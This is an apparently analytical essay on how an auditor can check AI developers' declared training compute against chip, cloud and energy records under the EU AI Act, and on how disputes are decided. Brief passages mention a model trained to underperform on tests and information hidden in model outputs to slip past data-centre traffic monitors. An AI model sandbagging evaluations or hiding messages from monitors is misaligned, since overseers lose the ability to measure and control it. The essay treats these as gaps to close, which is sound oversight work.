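Only the 20 per cent figure comes with a derivation. Erben and colleagues compared architecture-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 models and found an average ratio of 1.4 between them. At that ratio, the geometric mean of the two estimates is 18 per cent above the lower one, because √1.4 ≈ 1.18. They treat this 18 per cent as the error that remains after averaging and round it up to 20. They argue that developers could reasonably leave out techniques that use less compute than this, because those techniques fall within the margin of error.

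However, the 18 per cent only measures how far the geometric mean is from the two estimates. The mean always lies between them, even if both are far from the true value. Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the two methods give 2.0 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25. Their geometric mean is 2.4 × 10^25, which is 18 per cent above the lower estimate but more than twice the true figure.

The calculation also uses only the average ratio. Erben and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.68, so a ratio of 2.1 would not be unusual, and it would put the mean 44 per cent above the lower estimate.

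Omitting 20 per cent of the compute can be harmful even if 20 per cent is the correct error margin, because omissions always lower the total, while measurement errors can raise or lower it. If a developer used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and left out techniques that made up 19 per cent of it, it would declare 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that compute thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude, so even a large overestimate would only turn a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP into one of 4 × 10^25. Both figures are above the threshold, but the same doubling would push a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP over it.

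Under the proposal, the authority could still require a developer to count any technique that raised particular concerns about risk. The 20 per cent figure is defensible as a way to spare developers paperwork on minor techniques, but it is a poor guide to how much unexplained compute an auditor should accept.

### An uncertainty budget

A better-founded tolerance starts from the errors that an honest comparison would contain. Engineers list these in an uncertainty budget, which gives the likely size of each error and combines them into one. If the errors are small and independent, and each changes the result in proportion, the standard method is to add their squares and take the square root:

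combined error = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

Independent errors of 3 and 4 per cent combine to 5 per cent rather than 7, because they will sometimes point in opposite directions.

The budget below covers the hypothetical run at three levels of evidence. Each entry is a rough range, as a percentage of the training compute, that should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

| Source of error | Typical MFU only | Chip counters | Counters, job logs and a re-run training step |
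|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | ±50% | ±5% | ±5% |
| Recomputation | None | ±14% | ±2% |
| Restarts | ±4% | ±3% | ±1% |
| Token count | ±3% | ±3% | ±3% |
| Combined | ±50% | ±15% | ±6% |

Several entries follow from figures in earlier sections:

- **Utilisation:** The usual range of 20 to 60 per cent is 40 per cent plus or minus half of that value. Counters that are accurate to two percentage points reduce the error to a twentieth.
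- **Recomputation:** This matters only for counters. If the auditor doesn't know whether the developer recomputed nothing or every forward pass, the useful share of the operations could be anywhere from 75 to 100 per cent, which is 14 per cent either side of the midpoint.
- **Restarts:** Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B suggest that between 2 and 10 per cent of the time was lost, or 6 per cent plus or minus 4.
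- **Token count:** A developer that rounds to two significant figures could report 15 trillion tokens for anything from 14.5 to 15.5 trillion.

The other entries are assumptions for illustration.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest single error. If an auditor has only a typical MFU, even a perfect token count would still leave the combined error at 50 per cent. An auditor with counters would gain most by having the developer re-run a training step to measure recomputation, which alone would cut the combined error from 15 to about 7 per cent.

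If the auditor uses the combined error as the tolerance, the residual of 13 per cent passes with the first two sets of evidence and fails with the third. But the combined error for the third set may be too low, because its 5 per cent for utilisation comes from controlled tests. Replacing that figure with 12 per cent, the largest average difference that Pedersen and colleagues found in big real jobs, raises the combined error to about 13 per cent, almost exactly the size of the residual.

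A tolerance that depends on the available evidence also rewards bad record-keeping. A developer could raise its tolerance from 6 or 15 per cent to 50 per cent by turning off its counters. The authority could avoid this by basing the tolerance on the records it expects a developer of that size to keep. If those records were missing, the tolerance would stay the same and the developer would have to explain the larger residual in some other way.

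### Errors that do not cancel

Adding squares is valid only for independent errors. Suppose an auditor uses the same utilisation figure for 12 monthly estimates of equal size, and the figure is 5 per cent too high. Each estimate is then 5 per cent too high, and so is the total. If each month had its own independent error of 5 per cent, the error in the total would be only 1.4 per cent.

The budget also doesn't cover errors that both figures share, such as a wrong parameter count used to calculate both the declared compute and the developer's MFU, because these errors don't change the residual.

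A dishonest developer can also choose its errors so that they all hide compute. With the evidence in the third column, it could understate utilisation by 5 per cent, overstate recomputation by 2 per cent, overstate restarts by 1 per cent and understate its tokens by 3 per cent. Each claim would be within the normal range, but together they would hide about 11 per cent of the compute, nearly twice the combined error of 6 per cent.

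The authority should keep the tolerance at 6 per cent and look at the pattern of claims when a residual exceeds it. A tolerance of 11 per cent would allow for an honest developer with four errors in the same direction, but this would be rare if the errors were independent. The higher tolerance would mostly benefit developers that had arranged for their errors to line up.

### False alarms and missed violations

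Any tolerance will produce both false alarms, where an honest declaration has a residual above the tolerance, and missed violations, where a false declaration has a residual below it. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but increases missed violations.

Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.5 per cent, which roughly matches the 15 per cent range for chip counters. One developer honestly declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Another declares the same amount but has hidden a further 20 per cent, so its real total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor opens an inquiry only if the metered compute, after all documented adjustments, exceeds the declaration by more than the tolerance.

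| Tolerance | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing the hidden 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 15% | 2% | 25% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 30% | Less than 0.01% | 91% |

A tolerance of 30 per cent would almost never flag an honest developer, but it would miss the hidden training nine times out of ten. Only better measurements reduce both kinds of mistake. If the standard deviation fell to 3 per cent, a tolerance of 10 per cent would lead to each mistake in fewer than one case in 2,000.

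At any given tolerance, more honest declarations also mean more false alarms. In 2025, Erben and colleagues mentioned aggressive projections in which hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2026, and warned that regulators might not have the staff to assess them. With 200 honest declarations and the less precise measurements, a tolerance of 5 per cent would cause about 50 false alarms and a tolerance of 10 per cent about 18. If another five declarations each left out 20 per cent of the compute, the 10 per cent tolerance would catch four or five of them, but about four-fifths of all alarms would still concern honest developers.

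A difference larger than the tolerance is weak evidence of dishonesty on its own. It makes sense to set a tight tolerance if exceeding it only leads to a request for more records, and a much wider one if exceeding it leads to a penalty.

The method of measurement can also cause false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers assuming that declared jobs ran at high utilisation, so that developers can't hide work by claiming low utilisation. At an assumed MFU of 50 per cent, the declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP should have taken 5.06 million chip-hours. If the developer really achieved only 40 per cent, it used 6.32 million. The difference of 1.26 million chip-hours is 16 per cent of all the metered time, and the developer has no other job to attribute it to.

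The report proposes assuming the best utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, instead of a deliberate overestimate. It also proposes helping less efficient developers reach that level, possibly with compensation. These remedies could work in a treaty between a few states, but a regulator would struggle to tell companies how to tune their software, and an inefficient training run isn't an offence.

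### Declarations near the threshold

The Commission's margin of 30 per cent gives the hypothetical declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP a range from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The European threshold is inside that range, so a developer could meet the required accuracy without establishing whether its model is above or below it. The same is true of any declaration between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

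The margin the guidelines allow for estimates doesn't change the threshold, which the AI Act sets at 10^25 with no margin. The Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If a developer estimates 9 × 10^24 and the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, the estimate is accurate enough for the guidelines, but the model is still above the threshold.

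The guidelines also don't specify how confident a developer must be that its estimate is within 30 per cent of the true figure. The estimate only has to be that accurate in the developer's "best judgement". A developer that is 95 per cent sure of being within 30 per cent has a much better estimate than one that is 68 per cent sure.

The error an auditor can tolerate depends on how far the declared compute is from the threshold. In the example, the gap is 1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 per cent of the declared compute, so the auditor needs a combined error smaller than that to be reasonably sure which side of the threshold the model is on. For a declaration of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of 30 per cent would not change the developer's duties.

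Engineers who test products against a limit deal with this problem by using a guard band, a zone around the limit that is as wide as the measurement error. They treat a result outside the band as settled and a result inside it as uncertain. The bands for the three levels of evidence in the uncertainty budget are:

| Combined error | Treat as below | Uncertain | Treat as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Under 9.4 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25 | Over 1.06 × 10^25 |
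| 15% | Under 8.5 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25 | Over 1.15 × 10^25 |
| 50% | Under 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | Over 1.5 × 10^25 |

The earlier reconciliation gave a possible total of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is in the uncertain zone whichever evidence the auditor has.

Either the authority or the developer has to bear the uncertainty in such a result. If the authority bears it, a model counts as above the threshold only when its measured compute is above the whole band. With an error of 15 per cent, developers could then train models with up to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP and expect no consequences, and they would have little reason to help make the measurement more precise. If the developer bears it, a model counts as above the threshold from 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This encourages developers to keep good records, but it lowers the limit of 10^25 FLOP that legislators set.

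It is probably best to divide the burden of proof. The developer keeps the logs and can reduce the uncertainty more easily than anyone else, so it should have to produce more evidence when a result is inside the band. If that evidence is complete and the result is still uncertain, the authority should not treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This leniency does limited harm because the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

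A developer can also apply its own guard band. If it expects its estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent, it could start preparing to notify the Commission once the estimate reaches 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Why percentages fail for very large runs

A tolerance of 5 per cent on a training run of 10^27 FLOP would allow a discrepancy of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and enough to train several undeclared models that would each be subject to the Act's strictest duties.

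| Declared compute (FLOP) | 5% of the declaration (FLOP) | An absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5 × 10^23 | 10% |
| 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 | 1% |
| 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 | 0.1% |

A tolerance set as a fixed percentage allows a larger absolute difference as training runs grow. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models increased four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs, and the difference allowed for them, would grow a hundredfold in about three years.

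An absolute limit, such as 10^24 FLOP of unexplained compute, would stay the same however much compute a developer used, so large developers could not meet it. With an error of only 6 per cent, the uncertainty in a run of 10^27 FLOP is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 60 times the limit. Every honest developer of that size would be under permanent inquiry. To meet the limit, utilisation would have to be measured to within a tenth of a per cent, which nobody is likely to achieve. The auditor would instead need evidence about what individual jobs did, so that the conclusion no longer depended on subtracting one very large number from another.

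A percentage limit works for checking the declared compute of one model, since a 5 per cent error in a declaration of 10^27 FLOP doesn't affect whether the model is above 10^25 or 10^26. Ruling out an undeclared model requires an absolute limit, because the compute needed to train one doesn't depend on how much the developer used for other work. An authority that wanted to do both could apply whichever limit was smaller. With limits of 5 per cent and 10^24 FLOP, the percentage would apply to declarations below 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the absolute limit to larger ones.

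### Several reports from one developer

A developer that knows the tolerance can keep each discrepancy just below it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of a similar strategy, in which a party commits several ambiguous violations that add up to a significant one. Comparing reports over time makes such strategies harder to carry out.

Suppose two developers each submit six reports of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the tolerance is 6 per cent. Each residual is a percentage of the compute declared in that report, and a positive residual means the chips appear to have done more than the developer declared.

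| Report | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% |
| 2 | −4% | +4% |
| 3 | +2% | +6% |
| 4 | −6% | +3% |
| 5 | +3% | +5% |
| 6 | −1% | +4% |
| Sum, ignoring signs | 21% | 27% |
| Sum, with signs | −1% | +27% |

If the auditor tests only the absolute size of each residual, both developers pass all six times. Adding up the absolute sizes doesn't separate them well either, because when the auditor ignores the direction of honest errors, they accumulate almost as fast as hidden training.

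A signed test uses only the direction of each residual. If honest errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all six are positive is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent. The test is simple and doesn't require the auditor to know the size of the errors, but it treats a residual of 0.1 per cent the same as one of 6 per cent.

A cumulative test adds the residuals, keeping their signs, and compares the sum with its expected error. Inspectors of nuclear material use such tests to detect small, long-running losses. For six independent reports with an error of 6 per cent each, the expected error of the sum is 6 × √6, or about 15 per cent of one report. Developer A's sum is well within this range, but Developer B's is far outside it, with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of unexplained compute, although no single residual exceeded the tolerance.

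The cumulative test relies on the errors being independent. If the chip counters always read 3 per cent too high, an honest developer would accumulate a residual of about 18 per cent over six reports and fail. The auditor should therefore check whether other developers with the same chips and software show the same bias, and subtract it if they do. Even a small bias will eventually push the sum over the limit, so the authority would also need a rule for resetting the sum, for example after accepting an explanation.

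When the reported runs differ in size, the auditor should add the residuals in FLOP rather than as percentages. Residuals of +5 per cent on a run of 10^26 FLOP and −5 per cent on a run of 10^24 FLOP sum to zero as percentages, but they leave a net 4.95 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained.

### The example of emissions trading

The European Union makes a similar comparison for greenhouse gases. Under its emissions trading system, power stations and factories must surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. An operator can calculate its emissions from the fuel and materials it uses, much as a developer calculates compute from parameters and tokens, or it can measure them in the chimney. Implementing Regulation 2018/2066 generally requires operators that measure their emissions to corroborate the result with a calculation. It also limits the uncertainty of the measurements, so an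 operator can't get a larger difference accepted by installing worse instruments.

Independent verifiers then examine the annual report. Implementing Regulation 2018/2067 sets a materiality level, the size at which errors become serious enough to affect the verifier's conclusion. The level is 5 per cent of reported emissions for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2 per cent for larger ones. The verifier considers errors together as well as individually, so several small errors can add up to a material one. Operators must correct the errors that the verifier reports to them, even those below the materiality level.

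Three of these features would also work well for compute: a minimum quality of measurement, a stricter percentage for larger operators, and a duty to correct known errors of any size. A regulator could adopt them without waiting for tamper-resistant meters.

These percentages would not transfer to training compute, because the operations performed in a chip-hour can easily vary threefold, whereas a fuel's carbon content largely determines how much carbon dioxide it produces when burned. Even with the stricter level for large installations, the permitted error still grows with emissions, though more slowly. Two per cent of 5 million tonnes is 100,000 tonnes, five times the 20,000 tonnes allowed at 5 per cent of 400,000 tonnes.

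The consequences of an error are different too. An operator of any size that under-reports its emissions by 1 per cent avoids paying for 1 per cent of them, so a percentage is a reasonable measure of the harm. With compute thresholds, an error of 1 per cent can determine whether a developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks, while an error of 50 per cent in a much larger declaration may have no effect on what the developer has to do.

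## Evidence that can explain an unexplained difference

A residual above the tolerance has three possible explanations: somebody made a mistake, the developer and the auditor read the definition of training compute differently, or the developer concealed something. More than one explanation can apply to the same residual, but they tend to produce different patterns.

| Explanation | Direction | Timing | Recurrence |
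|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Either | Often begins with a change in software or record-keeping | Repeats until somebody corrects it, then disappears |
| Different reading | Depends on the disputed item | Coincides with one activity, such as generating data | Returns whenever the developer repeats that activity |
| Concealment | Chips did more than the developer declared | Falls where records are missing or hard to check, or when a model is near a threshold | Stays on the same side while the explanations change |

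The direction of the difference is the weakest of these signs. Hidden training makes recorded chip-hours exceed declared chip-hours, but so do most honest omissions, such as forgotten tests or unlogged idle time. If the records show fewer chip-hours than the developer declared, concealed training on the metered chips is less likely, though the developer may have used other chips.

Working out what each explanation would have left behind is more useful. In the hypothetical reconciliation, 0.80 million chip-hours remained unexplained:

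- If nobody logged some idle time, the cluster of 10,000 chips stood still for the equivalent of 80 hours.
- If the chips generated private text that the developer thought it could leave out, they produced about 1.4 trillion tokens at 10 per cent utilisation.
- If the developer concealed training of the declared model, that model processed about 1.9 trillion more tokens than the developer reported.

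An auditor can look for these traces, starting with the least intrusive evidence.

### The developer's inputs and plans

The auditor can first ask for the inputs to the declared figure: parameters, tokens, number formats, chip-hours, MFU and a list of what the developer left out. This takes little more than staff time. It can explain many differences caused by mistakes or differing definitions, because the auditor can repeat the calculation and check whether a correction removes the whole unexplained difference. But the inputs reveal the sizes of the model and its training data, which developers often keep secret.

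Plans made before the run are harder to tailor to a later dispute. Erben and colleagues note that developers usually do smaller trial runs, called scaling experiments, two to six weeks before the main training. By the time a developer commits its chips, it should have an expected MFU for each phase, an estimated hardware failure rate, and a minimum and maximum duration. Suppose the hypothetical developer had planned for an MFU of 44 per cent but reported 36 per cent once the auditor began asking questions. The lower figure shrinks the residual from 1.37 million chip-hours to 0.10 million, so the auditor should ask what slowed the training down.

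As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, none of this can expose a developer that falsifies its figures consistently. Agreement between a developer's own figures is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, although disagreement is a good reason to investigate. Comparing several developers would make the check more reliable, but still not conclusive. Direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

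### Cloud and energy records

A separate cloud company has less reason to support a false account. Records from its scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, may show whether anything was running during the 80 hours in question. If the chips had no jobs, the developer probably forgot to log idle time, and the auditor can accept its declared figure. If the chips had jobs, the auditor can reject that explanation but still doesn't know what the jobs computed.

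Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify jobs from measurements of clusters or individual servers, using either fixed rules or a machine-learning model. This might tell training apart from text generation, but it would be less reliable at telling declared training apart from additional training of the same model. A developer that rents a whole cluster may run its own scheduler, which would leave the cloud company with little more than a record of the reservation.

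These records take little effort to provide. They show when a customer ran large jobs and how large they were, but needn't include the customer's code or training data. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as "medium" in effectiveness and "relatively invasive", and classify them as new to export-control enforcement.

An auditor can also use energy records to check idle time. Suppose each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts in training and 0.4 kilowatts when idle. If the whole cluster were idle for 80 hours, its power would fall from 14 to 4 megawatts, which hourly readings would show clearly. If a tenth of the chips were idle throughout the run instead, the cluster would draw about 13 megawatts, and the auditor would need to know its normal consumption precisely to detect the difference.

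A single energy total for the run is much less useful. Idling for 80 hours would save 800 megawatt-hours, or about 7 per cent of the run's total, so an error of 10 per cent in the assumed power per chip would hide the difference. Erben and colleagues therefore say that energy data must be granular enough. They suggest getting the data through the AI Act's documentation rules or companies' environmental reporting, but this remains a proposal.

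Power readings from the electricity supplier or the site's owner would be the most independent. They cost little where meters already exist, and show roughly when a cluster was in use and how heavily. They can rule out long idle periods, but high power use could come from declared training, concealed training or many other jobs.

### A benchmark on the same cluster

Repeating a short stretch of training on the cluster tests whether the developer's MFU figure is right. At an MFU of 40 per cent, each of the hypothetical run's million steps takes 6.32 chip-hours, or about 2.3 seconds on 10,000 chips. An hour-long benchmark would cover nearly 1,600 steps and use 10,000 chip-hours, about 0.1 per cent of the metered time.

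If the benchmark instead took 2.5 seconds per step, the declared training would have needed 6.94 million chip-hours, and the residual would fall from 0.80 million to 0.18 million. The auditor could then attribute most of the original residual to a mistaken MFU. If the steps did take 2.3 seconds, a mistaken MFU wouldn't explain the residual, but the benchmark wouldn't show what the chips had done with the remaining time.

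The developer can run the benchmark without revealing its training data, because a dense model takes about as long to process random tokens as real text. The measured speed may differ from the original run's if the developer deliberately slows the benchmark, or if repairs or new software have changed the cluster since then. Developers already measure speed in their scaling experiments, but apparently no one has published a test of using a benchmark to check declared compute.

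### Checkpoints and training transcripts

Records made during training can show how fast the original run progressed. At 2.3 seconds per step, checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps should be about 38 minutes apart. If every interval is longer, the training was slower than the developer reported. If a few intervals contain most of the missing 80 hours, the auditor knows which days to examine. The timestamps are reliable only if the developer gave someone else hashes of the checkpoints during the run.

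In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a fuller record called a "training transcript", which much of the later work builds on. It contains the training settings (including the random seed), the data in the order the model processed them, and a series of checkpoints. Shavit adapted the idea from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for developers to show that they had trained a model themselves.

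In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware also saves a copy of the parameters in its memory at random times and records a hash of them. When inspectors later examine a chip, the developer must produce a transcript of a run that leads to those parameters. A copy saved during the hypothetical developer's unexplained hours would have to match the declared run or another documented job. If it matched neither, an arithmetic mistake or a different definition could not explain the mismatch.

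Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. For a company with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of a violation within 30 days of its end. The calculation assumes that each chip saves a copy about once every ten days. It applies only to runs that use at least twice the limit, because a copy saved during the first 10^25 FLOP would not be evidence of a violation. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to examine more chips.

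Chips can't yet log parameters because they lack the necessary firmware. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this capability is one to five years away. Until then, an auditor would have to rely on checkpoints that the developer saves.

Transcripts contain almost everything a developer might want to protect. Shavit therefore proposes that the developer first hand over only hashes, and later load the full transcript into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. The auditor would learn whether the transcript passed the tests without seeing the data or parameters.

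### Re-running segments of the training

To test a transcript, an auditor restores one of its checkpoints, repeats the next stretch of training on the listed data, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor repeats only randomly chosen segments.

Suppose the hypothetical run consists of 10,000 segments of 100 steps each. Re-running 50 of them would take about 32,000 chip-hours, or 0.5 per cent of the declared training. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, the auditor would have a 92 per cent chance of selecting at least one false segment.

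The developer must commit to its checkpoints before it learns which segments the auditor will choose, since otherwise it could prepare only those. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by outside providers, the provider publishes a combined hash of its saved states before sampling begins. *SciCheck* (2026), which checks training runs in scientific research, reduces the storage this requires. After each pass through the data, the researcher publishes a combined hash of the checkpoints. A random number generated only after that determines which segments to keep, and the researcher can delete the rest.

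A language-model developer, which may go through most of its data only once, could do the same every day. In the example, it would accumulate about 300 checkpoints a day, each 1.2 terabytes, for a daily total of 360 terabytes. Keeping a checkpoint for every segment until the end would take about 12,000 terabytes.

Re-running segments of the training can correct a wrong parameter count or token count and show how much computation the chips repeated. It can also rule out additional training of the declared model if each segment starts from exactly the parameters with which the previous one ended, because the developer could not have trained the model further between segments without recording it. The first segment must also start from untrained parameters. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate these from a short seed with a known procedure, so that nobody can present the second half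 of a long run as a complete one.

An unbroken chain doesn't show whether a different model was trained in the remaining hours. It also doesn't settle disputes about definitions, because the developer and the auditor can agree on which operations were performed and still disagree about which ones to count.

#### Results from 2026

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a system that records a signed fingerprint of the model and data at every update and replays 1 per cent of the updates while training continues. They used models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, trained on two chips, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and at most 11 per cent to memory use. It detected nearly all insertions, removals and substitutions of training data that were large enough to plant harmful behaviour in a model.

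This is promising for checking token counts, since 1.9 trillion undeclared tokens would require about 127,000 extra updates in the hypothetical run. However, the practical version of the system depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. At a larger scale, the overhead would also be a problem, since 19 per cent would add 1.2 million chip-hours to the 6.32 million of declared training, more than the residual the auditor wanted to explain. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

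*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model they cannot inspect. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. It later repeats the computations for a sample of blocks in a protected area of a processor, where the provider cannot tamper with them. The customer receives only the results of the checks, so the provider can keep its parameters secret without a separate trusted cluster.

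Recording the necessary data added 11 to 28 per cent to the training time of Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 per cent of the blocks would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped half of the training steps, and an 87 per cent chance of catching one that skipped a quarter. A developer that under-reports its compute wants to hide extra steps instead, so these detection rates don't apply directly.

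Storage would be a problem for a large pre-training run. Recording 2,048 training samples for Qwen3-14B took 179 to 304 gigabytes. One step of the hypothetical run processes almost as many texts, so a million steps would produce more than 160,000 terabytes at the lower rate. This estimate doesn't adjust for the run's model being about seven times as large as Qwen3-14B. An auditor would need a sparser record for such a run.

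#### Numerical error

Rerunning a training segment rarely produces exactly the same parameters, even if the developer reported it honestly. Chips round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total, and a different chip or program may use a different order. These small differences accumulate from step to step. *SciCheck* allows for them by comparing the final error with the distance the parameters moved during the segment.

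Jin and colleagues found that the error grew as blocks covered more layers and steps, but in training with 16-bit numbers it remained orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter changes an attacker would need to make. Checks on text generation were less successful, because 16-bit errors were sometimes as large as the changes caused by deliberate tampering. Using 32-bit numbers reduced these errors by three to four orders of magnitude. An auditor can therefore have more confidence in recomputed training than in recomputed 16-bit text generation, which matters if the developer attributes the unexplained difference to generating synthetic data.

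Small numerical errors do not make the method secure against a determined developer. Shavit acknowledges that researchers had found ways to defeat the original proof-of-learning checks, and leaves a provably secure and efficient method to future work. The problem is harder in a compute audit because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on faking another than the original training cost. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

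### Traffic into and out of the data centre

For hours outside the declared run, an auditor could examine what entered and left the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all traffic on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside. The operator keeps the original data. If the auditor later questions a period, the operator must send the data from that period to a secure facility for checking.

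The auditor receives only hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see everything the auditor receives, so the operator doesn't have to trust the auditor's equipment. The device would also remove unnecessary variation in the traffic, such as in its exact timing, to make hidden messages harder to send.

Suppose the hypothetical developer says it used the missing 0.80 million chip-hours to answer customers. With the same model and 10 per cent utilisation, the chips would have generated about 1.4 trillion tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of overhead per token, so those tokens would have produced about 280 terabytes of outgoing traffic. If the device had recorded only a small fraction of that, the developer would need a different explanation.

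The device would not record traffic between chips inside the data centre, so it could not show directly that a concealed training run had taken place. It is meant to stop the results of such a run from leaving the data centre unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, with cheaper components, but they have not yet tested the complete design. They consider information hidden in a model's outputs the largest remaining gap, and closing it depends partly on making those outputs exactly reproducible.

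### The model's performance and the people who trained it

An auditor can also test the finished model without any chip records. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating its training compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does for some closed models. If a model performs far better than expected for its declared compute, the developer may have under-reported it. Erben and colleagues think this method could be used for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below a threshold. The tests cost little compared with training and reveal no more than access to the model does.

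This check is too weak to explain the hypothetical residual. Shavit notes that a model's prediction error falls at best logarithmically as compute increases, so 13 per cent more training would barely change its scores. High scores can also result from efficient training, distillation from a stronger model, or letting the finished model do more calculation before it answers. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, so an ordinary score does not rule out concealment. An unexpectedly good score can still justify asking for records.

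Employees may know why a log is missing or who decided to leave a job out of the declaration. Erben and colleagues recommend confidential reporting channels for staff at developers and cloud companies, and note that the AI Act already extends the European Union's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Testimony can help an auditor distinguish a mistake from concealment when the chip records would look the same either way. The auditor should still compare the testimony with those records, because an employee may have seen only part of the run or misunderstood which operations the developer had to count.

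## Who decides a dispute, and by what procedure

Someone has to decide what follows when the evidence doesn't fully explain a difference between declared compute and chip records. No authority appears to have ruled on a disputed training-compute figure yet. The European Union has the most detailed procedure that could apply, although it covers all of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and isn't specific to compute.

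A developer can argue that its model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, or accept that it took more and argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The Act sets out a procedure only for the second argument, so a developer that disputes the compute figure has to do so in its answers to the European Commission, in its defence against a fine, or in court.

### From a doubt to a formal request

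The hypothetical developer declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore never notified the Commission. Under Article 90 of the Act, however, an advisory panel of scientists can still send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of one of the panel's rules, a simple majority of the members must approve an alert, which would mean 31 votes. An alert allows the Commission to investigate but doesn't establish how much compute the model used.

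Companies that build on a model can also complain about its developer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. They may have their own interest in the compute figure, because the figure can affect their duties if they modify the model.

Article 91 then lets the Commission request the documentation the developer must keep, and any other information necessary to assess whether it complies with the Act. This wording is broad enough to cover job logs and checkpoint records. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can send it only to the model's developer, so it can't make an independent cloud company hand over billing records this way. Records the developer does not control are the most valuable in a dispute, and the Commission would have to obtain them through the developer or with the cloud company's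 consent.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the details. The Commission may demand access to the model, including its parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention training logs or the training cluster. An evaluation mainly shows what a finished model can do, which is weak evidence of how much compute went into it, so a request for documents would usually be more useful in a dispute about FLOP.

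According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. Articles 90 to 93 do not give it these powers when it investigates the models themselves.

### Accepting the number and denying the risk

Under Article 52, a developer may argue in its notification to the Commission that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but it must demonstrate this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The procedure doesn't help a developer whose only argument is that its model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, because using the procedure means conceding that the model crossed it.

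The Commission may not need to settle the number either. It can designate a model as posing systemic risk using criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, capabilities, number of users and training compute. Under the annex, the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training can also indicate compute. The Commission could therefore designate the hypothetical model whether its total was 9 × 10^24 or 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, if the other criteria supported the decision.

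Under Article 52, a developer must wait at least six months after a designation to request a reassessment, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the designation. Suppose that a year later it finds a lost log showing that its chips were idle during the disputed hours. The developer would call this a new reason because it only just found the log, while the Commission could reply that the log describes events before the designation. Article 52 doesn't settle the question. It also has no reassessment procedure for a developer that overestimated its compute, notified the Commission and now wants to withdraw the notification.

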